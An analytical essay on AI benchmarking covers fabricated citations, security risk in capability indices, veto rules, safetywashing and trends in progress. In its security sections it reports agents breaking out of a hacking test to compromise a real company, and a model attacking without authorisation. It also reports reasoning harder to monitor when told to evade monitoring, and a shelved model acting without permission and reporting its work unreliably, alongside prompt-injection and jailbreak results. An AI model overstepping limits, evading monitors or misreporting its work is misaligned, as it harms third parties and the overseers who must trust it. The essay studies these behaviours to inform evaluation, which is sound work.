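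A study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found far fewer fabricated references, 4,046 in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The direction of this trend is much clearer than its level. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found altogether. Part of the gap may arise because Topaz and colleagues counted cases they identified, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a total that includes cases that are hard to confirm.

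Smaller studies of conferences found increases too. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one fabricated reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of these conferences.

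### A wrong answer or a different kind of harm?

An evaluator could count each fabricated source as one more wrong answer and choose a suitable k. This is reasonable when only the person who asked for the source will use it, since a mistake would affect only her and she can decide how much to check.

A reader doesn't know which references are fabricated, however, so she has to check the real ones too, and the cost of checking isn't proportional to the number of fabrications. Suppose it costs her $1 in time to check a reference and $50 to rely on a fabricated one. If 10% are fabricated, relying on them unchecked costs an average of $5 per reference, so she checks them all for $1 each. If a better model reduces the share to 4%, relying on them unchecked costs $2, so she still checks them all. Apart from having fewer references to replace, she saves nothing until the share falls below 2%. An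 index with a constant exchange rate would nevertheless rise steadily as the share fell from 10%.

Checking sources can take more time than the model saved. Opening the 113 links in a typical report from Google's agent would take almost an hour at 30 seconds per link. Writing the report faster would not help a user who would have spent less than an hour finding the sources herself.

Software can do some of this work. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links and let them correct their answers. The share of links confirmed as broken fell below 1% for all three, although the tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because websites blocked it. A smaller model used the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged. Even a working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, and someone usually has to read the page to find out.

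Fabrication also often harms people other than the person using the model. An author saves time by letting a model write her reference list, while reviewers and readers lose time looking for papers that don't exist. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. Later authors may copy these references without looking up the papers. If each author sets the penalty for fabrication based only on her own losses, it will be too low to account for everyone else's.

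This is a good reason to count fabricated sources separately in work meant for publication, instead of treating them like wrong answers to quiz questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* goes further, describing a separate legal test in which a single material hallucination reduces a task's score to zero.

### Do better models fabricate less?

A common reply is that fabrication will disappear as models improve. Some evidence supports this. Besides the improvement from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini, Naser cites an earlier study by Walters and Wilder in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. In Naser's own results, larger models also fabricated less than smaller ones in the same family. For example, Llama 4 Maverick fabricated 33.5% of its references, while the smaller Llama 4 Scout fabricated 49.4%.

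Greater knowledge also reduces the number of wrong answers, even if a model is no better at declining to answer. With an accuracy of 52% and a hallucination rate of 54%, Grok 4.5 answered about 26% of the AA-Omniscience questions wrongly. If its accuracy rose to 80% and its hallucination rate stayed the same, it would answer about 11% wrongly. But people who ask such a model harder questions might not notice the improvement.

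The results for Haiku and Grok show that progress isn't automatic. Kalai and colleagues note that search reduces hallucination, but when a search fails to find the answer, guessing still improves a model's expected score under ordinary scoring. Developers may therefore keep training models to guess unless they or the evaluators change the scoring.

The studies of published papers can't show whether models are improving, because the number of fabricated references depends on how often models fabricate, how many people use them, and how carefully those people check. If use grows fivefold while the fabrication rate halves and people check as carefully as before, published papers will contain two and a half times as many fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, and suggest that it may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants that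 generate citations automatically.

Changes to the tests also make long-term comparisons difficult. The current version of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. A new model's hallucination rate could therefore be higher than Grok 4.5's 54% simply because the questions are harder.

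## Counting security risk

A fabricated reference is a fault whoever receives it, so the only dispute is how heavily to penalise it. With security, people can also disagree about whether a higher score is good news. One reason is that "security" in a model's profile can mean three different things:

- skill at finding flaws in software and *exploiting* them, which means using a flaw to break in or take control
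- weaknesses in the model's own work, such as flaws in the code it writes or a tendency to obey an attacker's instructions
- actions beyond what anyone authorised, such as connecting to a computer outside the task

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), in July 2026 agents taking a test of cyber skill called ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for AI developers. The agents had to go outside the test to do this, and without their hacking skill they would probably have failed to get in. A weighted average can't represent this combined effect, because a point of skill adds the same amount to the average whether or not the model stays within its limits.

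### A skill that is also a danger

The table compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The results come from OpenAI's launch tables of September 2026, except the jailbreak row, which comes from *Path to Astra*. A *jailbreak* is a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Known flaws turned into working attacks | 78.5% | 100% |
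| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | The same, using recently disclosed flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Known flaws turned into working attacks | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Programs understood without their source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Cyber jailbreaks | Forbidden requests refused | 59% | 91.5% |
| Computer-use safety | Misbehaviour on tasks chosen to provoke it | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| ExploitGym honeypot | Attempts on off-limits targets | 48.2% | 0% |

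The first four rows measure skill, so better results in them would raise a capability index that included them, just as better results in mathematics would. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties the company's precautions to what a model can do, treats the same skill as a danger. The same measurement should therefore count positively in a capability index and negatively in a risk assessment.

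In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at that level. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that broke out of a browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation that used current software with no planted flaws, success on easy challenges rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra.

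The last three rows of the table suggest that Astra is also safer. But the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models in simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Whether unauthorised action has become more or less common therefore depends on the test. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's when it told both models to evade monitoring.

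Hacking skill isn't simply bad, since defenders need it to find flaws before attackers do. Suppose each legitimate use of some extra skill does good worth B, each harmful use does damage worth H, and a share u of all uses is harmful. The average effect of a use is

(1 − u)B − uH

which is positive only if u is less than B/(B + H). If a harmful use does 99 times as much damage as a legitimate use does good, the extra skill is beneficial only while fewer than 1% of uses are harmful. An index gives each component a weight with a fixed sign, but here the correct sign depends on who can use the model.

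OpenAI tries to keep u low by restricting access. The public version of Astra can review and patch code but refuses to demonstrate how to exploit a flaw. A small group of testers got access to the more advanced abilities first. Widening or narrowing that group could change whether Astra's hacking skill does more good than harm, without changing any of its scores.

### Flaws in a model's own work

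A coding benchmark usually runs the model's program and checks that it does what the task asked. This can miss security flaws, because attackers use programs in ways that the tests don't try. A login page might pass every test by accepting the right password and rejecting a wrong one, but still let in anyone who types a fragment of database code into the username field.

OpenAI's launch tables have six rows of coding results for Astra, but none measures how often the code contains a security flaw. The cyber results don't measure this either, because finding a flaw on request is a different task from avoiding one while building something else. A higher coding score therefore doesn't show whether Astra's code is more secure than Sol's. A model that is good at finding flaws could check its own code, but someone has to ask for the check or build it into the process.

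To see whether security improves along with coding, an evaluator needs to know whether each program works and whether it is secure. The invented models from earlier complete 60 and 80 coding tasks out of 100. Suppose that 30% of the working programs from each contain a serious flaw.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 60 | 80 |
| Working and secure | 42 | 56 |
| Working but flawed | 18 | 24 |

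The share of flawed programs hasn't changed, but the new model produces a third more of them. The share would have to fall to 22.5% to keep the number of flawed programs at 18. A buyer who can detect the flaws gains 14 secure programs. If nobody detects them, customers' data pass through six more programs that an attacker could exploit. Both the share and the number of flawed programs matter, but a coding score doesn't include either.

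Resistance to manipulation is easier to measure. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, InjecAgent, tests whether an agent obeys planted malicious instructions. Among the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, resistance ranged from 31% to 94%.

Larger models in the same family were not clearly harder to manipulate. GPT-4.1-nano resisted 94% of the attacks, while the larger GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 each resisted 87%. The small version of Llama 3.1 resisted 32%, and a version almost nine times as large resisted 35%. These percentages exclude attempts in which the model produced unusable output, which made up as much as 61% of a model's attempts, so small differences mean little. The models are also old, but the results are still a reason not to assume that resistance improves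 whenever a capability index rises.

### Why an average understates risk

The harm from misuse depends on several quantities that multiply:

expected harm = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × share that then succeed × damage per success

Access affects the number of attempts. The factors that determine expected harm multiply, so if any one of them is zero, there is no expected harm. A weighted average adds its components, so it can't reflect that greater skill matters less when the safeguards are strong.

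OpenAI reports that Sol refused 59% of jailbreak requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. On the recent flaws in ExploitBench, success rose from 5.5% to 39.0%. Multiplying the share that got through by the success rate gives about 2.3% for Sol and 3.3% for Astra, so the risk per attempt rises by nearly half. If we use success rates from ExploitGym instead, the product falls from 12.4% to 3.6%, because the gain in skill on that benchmark is too small to offset the improvement in refusals.

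This is only an illustration, since the jailbreak tests used different requests from the two benchmarks. It also leaves out OpenAI's monitoring of users and repeated attempts by an attacker. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker with ten tries would almost always get past Sol's refusals at least once, and would get past Astra's 59% of the time. Astra's advantage would shrink from nearly fivefold to less than twofold. Monitoring that blocks an account after the first few tries would restore much of that advantage, but refusal rates don't show how quickly OpenAI blocks accounts.

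Rare disasters cause a different problem, because they barely change an index. Suppose resistance to attack has a weight of 20%, and a new model fails disastrously on one task in 10,000 that the old model handled safely. This lowers the resistance score by 0.01 points out of 100 and the index by 0.002. If coding has a weight of 40%, a gain of 0.005 points in coding offsets the loss. But if customers give the model a million such tasks a day, it will fail disastrously about 100 times a day.

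An evaluator might never see a rare failure. If a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Astra's 0% on the honeypot test is good evidence that it does much better than Sol on such tests, but doesn't show that its true failure rate is zero. Sol's figure was 56% in *Path to Astra* and 48.2% in the launch tables two days later.

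### Veto rules and GPT-6.1 Astra

Under a *veto rule*, unlike a weighted average, a model fails if it scores below a set minimum on one component, whatever its other scores are. In the invented example, resistance to malicious instructions fell from 90% to 80%. If the minimum is 85%, the new model fails even if it completes every coding task. If the minimum is 75%, both models pass, and choosing between them requires another criterion.

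OpenAI applied something close to a veto in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. But it sometimes continued without asking permission or turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe, and it was less reliable at explaining what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

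The gains and the faults may be related, since a model that pushes through obstacles will finish more tasks but may also push through obstacles that someone put there on purpose. A benchmark that scores only completed tasks would give credit in both cases. An average of the new model's results might have supported releasing it, but the news reports don't give the scores needed to check this. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations but that the original report didn't name them.

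Jain also said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. This includes a veto, because someone has to decide where to set the minimum, and a stricter one will block more models that are useful. A veto makes it harder for a developer to excuse a bad safety result because the model is impressive, but only if the developer sets the minimum before the results arrive and outsiders can see it.

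OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating, after concluding that its safeguards were sufficient. Under its rule, OpenAI could release a model above a certain level of danger only if the model's safeguards met a certain standard. In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol both reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters.

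Veto rules also have drawbacks. A tiny difference around the minimum can reverse the decision, and test results are noisy. If the minimum is 85% and a model's true rate is 87%, it will fail a test of 100 attempts more than one time in five. Once a model passes, the rule gives its developer no reason to improve it further. A developer can also meet a minimum for refusing harmful requests by making the model refuse more requests of all kinds. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's safeguards sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work.

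### Subtracting risk or keeping it separate

An index could include risk by subtracting it from the total. One argument for this is that many people look only at the headline number, and leaving risk out in effect gives it a weight of zero. Releasing a model already involves accepting some risk in return for its benefits. Putting a number on that risk would force the developer to state how much it is accepting and let others check whether it applies the same standard to each release. Subtraction also rewards improvements at every level, whereas a veto rewards only those that bring a model up to the minimum.

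Security risk is hard to price. Suppose a model could contribute to a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected yearly loss is $100 million if the yearly chance of the attack is one in 1,000, but $1 million if it is one in 100,000. Past attacks are little guide to what a new kind of model makes possible, so two careful people could easily differ by this factor of 100. Their disagreement would affect the index more than most of the benchmarks do. The effect of an error in a coding weight is at least limited by how much coding scores can vary.

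Subtracting expected harm also mixes facts about the model with facts about its surroundings. If OpenAI gives more people access to Astra's advanced cyber skills, the expected harm changes, and so does the index, even though the model is the same. This would be appropriate in a measure of how a product affects the world, but confusing in a chart of technical progress, where a fall could mean either that models had become worse or that more people could use them.

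Most importantly, subtracting risk from capability can give the same total to models that need different precautions. Suppose one model scores 50 for capability and 10 for risk, and another scores 80 and 40. Both have a net score of 40, but the second may need restricted access, monitoring and isolated computers, while the first may need none of these. Someone deciding on precautions has to know the level of risk separately from the benefits.

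For that decision, it is better to keep risk separate. Subtracting it makes more sense when an organisation is deciding whether to use a particular model, because the organisation knows who will have access and can estimate how much damage a failure would do.

### What safety scores measure

Subtracting risk, or setting a minimum for it, requires a score that measures safety. In 2024, many of the available scores mostly measured capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, and then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark followed it. They turned every safety score round, where necessary, so that higher meant safer. These are some of the correlations:

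| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | +0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists them | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for attacks | −0.86 |

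Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the first three safety benchmarks were hardly distinct from them. A developer could raise its scores on these three by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing* and found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were susceptible to it.

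The bottom row shows the problem of sign. More capable models scored worse because they knew more that could help an attacker. A safety index that averaged TruthfulQA with WMDP might hardly move while models became both more truthful and more dangerous. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, since it could still fail to measure safety.

Later studies suggest that safety is not a single ability that an index could measure. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variation and three explained 77%. Along one of the three, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a higher score for refusing harmful requests can partly reflect a less useful model. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues,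 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models differently.

Safetywashing also remains possible. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model. Two years earlier, Ren and colleagues had criticised developers for using part of the same test as a safety measure.

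Other tests of behaviour are much less tied to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to behave unsafely when they act as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. Wang and colleagues found that models that did better on knowledge questions were more likely to complete customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but less likely to avoid blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second figure comes from only 21 models, and they describe their analysis as exploratory. Caution is warranted because an apparent trade-off between two of their safety scores, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared (+0.02) when they had 18.

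Their more solid finding is about how benchmarks calculate scores. In R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. The main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would identify all of them and be right 53% of the time, for an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

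AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks, and Wang and colleagues calculate safety from how much of each task the agent completes. The small version of Llama 3.1 ranked first among the 18 models, at 0.89, but it resisted only 32% of the planted instructions in InjecAgent and recognised only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge as safe. As in Robocurve's test of hazardous instructions to robots, a model may avoid some of the harm on AgentHarm through incompetence rather than refusal.

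## From scores to a rate of progress

Scores show which model is better, but people also want to know how quickly models are improving and whether the pace has changed. To turn scores into a speed, an analyst has to make four more choices:

- a date for each model
- a frontier rule, which settles which models the trend follows
- a curve to fit to those models
- whether the curve may bend at a *breakpoint*, a date at which one trend ends and another begins

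The slope of a fitted line is the number of points gained per year, which people read as the speed of progress.

Dates matter more when a trend depends on only a few models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Reading from Anthropic's chart, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the rise between them at about 8 points, or 48 points a year. But Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the gap would be three months if Mythos took another month to be fully released, which would lower the rate to 32 points a year. The newest part of the line will also look too steep if a chart dates public models by their release but models that are never released by the end of their training.

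The rule for choosing frontier models determines how many models affect the trend. Of 149 models from four years, Epoch AI kept only the 17 that set a new record on the ECI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried several other rules, such as following the main numbered releases of the three biggest developers. One rule drew a straight line between records instead of holding the best score flat until the next one, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same under every rule.

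### Records that belong to no model

An analyst could also take the highest score any model has reached on each benchmark and average these records. In the invented example, the old and new models both average 81.67% across coding, sound citations and resistance to malicious instructions. After the new release, the records are 80%, 95% and 90%, which average 88.33%. The average of the records has risen by almost 7 points, although the new model's average is no higher than the old one's.

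The average of the records is never lower than the best model's average, and it is higher unless one model holds or shares every record. If developers specialise, the gap can grow for years. A user could get some of the benefit by sending each task to the model that does it best, but a task that requires both good code and sound citations still needs a single model that can do both. The ECI avoids this problem because each point on its frontier is an actual model's score.

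### Why a slope depends on the scale

Suppose the best model scores 100 in the first year, 110 in the second, 120 in the third and 130 in the fourth. The table also shows these four models on a second scale that keeps them in the same order.

| Year | First scale | Gain | Second scale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 110 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 120 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 130 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

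Progress is steady on the first scale but doubles in speed every year on the second. Any order-preserving change of scale keeps the ranking the same, but it can turn a straight line into a curve that steepens or flattens. Benchmark scores can't show which scale is right for the ECI, because the formula can be rewritten for a new scale and still predict the same scores.

If METR's time horizons double at regular intervals, they form a straight line on a logarithmic chart and an ever steeper curve on a chart of hours. The same results can therefore show steady or accelerating progress, depending on whether we count doublings or hours. Epoch AI uses the logarithm when it tests whether horizons have accelerated, so it doesn't count a constant doubling time as acceleration.

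Some changes of scale are less harmful. Shifting every score by the same amount leaves the slope unchanged, and stretching the scale multiplies every slope by the same factor, so the ratio between two slopes stays the same. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI from public and internal benchmarks. Todd was told that Anthropic had fixed its scale by setting the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, whereas Epoch AI sets the original version at 130 and scores the second at about 134. If Anthropic also set GPT-5 at 150, 20 of its points equal about 16 of Epoch AI's. Its slopes would then be about a quarter too high to compare directly with Epoch AI's, but this wouldn't affect a claim that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

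That claim still assumes that ten points near the top of the scale are as much progress as ten points lower down. So does the phrase "two years of progress in one year". The latest gains are in a range that no earlier model reached, so we can't compare them with a past year's gains over the same range.

The time one developer takes to match another's record doesn't depend on the scale, because measuring it requires only knowing which model is better. But it shows who is catching up, not how fast the whole field is moving.

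### When the index changes

A trend line also needs scores that mean the same thing throughout. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, it replaced three tests that the leading models had nearly mastered with harder ones. VentureBeat reports that top models scored 50 or below on the new version, compared with 73 on the old one. GPT-6 Astra later scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3. Both drops came from changes to the index rather than the models. Plotting the top score on version 4.0 next to Astra's 53 would show a gain of only about 3 points over several generations of models.

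The cleanest solution is to run the old models on the new tests. This costs money, and developers may have withdrawn some of the models. The results may also fail to show early progress, since weak models all score near zero on a hard test.

The alternative is to *link* the versions using models that have scores on both. Suppose an older model scored 40 on version 4.1.1 and has no score on 4.3. Astra lost 8 points between the versions, so we could subtract 8 and estimate the older model's score at 32. But Astra also kept 87% of its score, and 87% of 40 is about 35. Astra's lead over the older model is 21 points by the first method and 18 by the second, and we can't tell from Astra's two scores which is right.

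Either method assumes that the change in tests affected both models alike. The score of a model that did especially well on the removed tests would fall more than Astra's, and the score of one that did well on the new tests would fall less. With more models scored on both versions, an analyst can check how consistent the losses are. The analyst must also assume that both versions measure the same ability. If one version consists mainly of exam questions and the next mainly of office work, a link can produce a continuous line, but that line no longer tracks a single ability. Each link also adds error, and an index that changes four times in a year needs four links.

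The ECI links tests by fitting all of them together, so it never has a single visible break. But it assumes that each benchmark's difficulty stays fixed, which fails if newer models have trained on the questions, as may have happened with six of the linking tests in Zhu's price index. Refitting also changes past scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 140.5 in Epoch AI's analysis of data up to December 2025, and 143.0 in the data Epoch AI used in September 2026. At 14 points a year, the difference equals about two months of progress.

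### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI fitted its 17 records with a single straight line and with two straight segments that meet at a breakpoint. It tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest errors. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, an increase of about 85%, which Epoch AI rounds to 90%.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters. Epoch AI therefore compared them using two standard scores that penalise extra parameters, and the bent line did better on both. When Epoch AI resampled the records 2,000 times, the bent line did better about 90% of the time on one score and 80% on the other. This is good evidence against a single straight line, but the size and timing of the change are uncertain. The 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and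 the breakpoint could fall anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

This test also compared only two shapes, so it couldn't distinguish a sudden bend from a gradual acceleration. The April 2026 report compared eight, including curves that grow exponentially and one that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well that curve predicted later results, mainly those from the next six months. This is a stricter test than fitting past data, because a flexible curve can follow the past closely and still forecast badly.

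Three of the four measures showed acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit each of these measures best. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

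Several other curves predicted almost as well on any one measure, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. It also warns that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

How we interpret a change in the trend depends on whether scores jumped once or began rising faster. In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their trend line was already almost 5 points above the one for non-reasoning models, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. An analyst who fits one continuous line through this period has to count that jump as part of the slope.

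The newer line is straight, so it shows fast progress since 2024 but no further acceleration. Extended to the start of 2027, it predicts a score of about 170 for a record-setting model, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. The width of that interval equals about eight months of progress at the current rate, and the interval assumes that the trend stays linear.

OpenAI has given a figure of 16.4 points a year. The choice of starting point alone can produce a difference of this size. Among OpenAI's models in Epoch AI's table, the slope is 14.1 points a year from o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro and 16.5 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro.

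### One model and two breakpoints

Mythos Preview shows how much one model can change a slope. Forecasting AI Futures reports that Anthropic tried several breakpoints on its internal index. With a break at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With a break at Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28.

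The second estimate depends almost entirely on Mythos, because the new trend covers only two months. Over that period, a one-point error in one score changes the slope between the two models by 6 points a year. Nine days after announcing Mythos, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which scored in line with the old trend. Because Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos, it didn't change the frontier, and a chart of record scores leaves it out.

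Outsiders estimated that Mythos would score about 161 on the public ECI, which Todd describes as on trend. Epoch AI's trend line for early April 2026 is at about 159.5, with an interval from 157 to 164 that includes the estimate. But the estimate came from converting Anthropic's own scores to Epoch AI's scale, so it was not an independent measurement. Todd was also told that 161 is probably slightly too high because of how Anthropic had anchored its index.

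Much of the disagreement is therefore about which models to compare Mythos with. It was a big jump from earlier Claude models, but roughly where people would have expected the frontier to be based on the best models from all developers. Both can be true if Anthropic had been behind. Todd thought one likely explanation was this kind of catching up, or chance, and another was an unusually large training run. A larger run can bring future progress forward, but it doesn't make the same jump repeatable every two months.

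### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By autumn, Anthropic had more models to compare. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined the company's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews with its staff. METR published its findings on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for this work, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

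METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's internal index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The table compares this with other readings of the evidence.

| Analysis | Speed-up |
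|---|---|
| Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Ord, allowing for a one-off jump at Mythos | 1.4 |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's main estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku report because METR included newer, unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of those models finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz says the internal models rule out the view that Mythos was a single step up and that progress was otherwise no faster, though someone who looked only at public models could still argue for it.

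Ord's figure comes from Rodriguez's *AI is now building AI twice as fast*. Ord treats Mythos as the product of a much larger training run, so he counts part of the rise as a jump instead of a steeper slope. Epoch AI faced the same choice with reasoning models. Rodriguez calls Ord's argument a fair point about the test scores, but adds that most of METR's alternative analyses still gave a figure near two. She also cites the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who points out that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

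The figure of 1.4 for all developers could mean that Anthropic was catching up, or that its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' were. Epoch AI's public scores support the first explanation, even if the steps on their scale aren't equal. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and the first Claude model to score higher, Opus 4, came out five months later. GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5 passed it in less than seven weeks. The intervals around these scores overlap, so the exact lags are uncertain. But a developer that is catching up must improve faster than the frontier, and it can't keep gaining in that way once it leads.

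METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal rate was a quarter higher than the baseline suggests, a speed-up of 1.9 becomes 1.5. METR also notes that the index could overstate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. But the index could also understate it. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's mathematics scores haven't started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

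### AI assistance or larger inputs

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since.

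The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer increased inputs as another explanation. A developer that spends more on computing, staff and data can improve its models faster even if AI contributes nothing to the research. METR is confident that the most obvious input, faster growth in training compute, didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic. According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it lasted.

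The two explanations are hard to separate because AI assistance is itself expensive, as the spending of OpenAI's researchers on agents shows. If a company doubles its spending on agents and its research speeds up, an analyst could attribute the gain to AI or to the larger budget. The difference matters for forecasts because a speed-up from spending can last only while spending keeps growing, whereas one from better models could compound, with each model helping to build the next. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times.

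In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Experiments still need computing power, and someone has to choose which ones to run.

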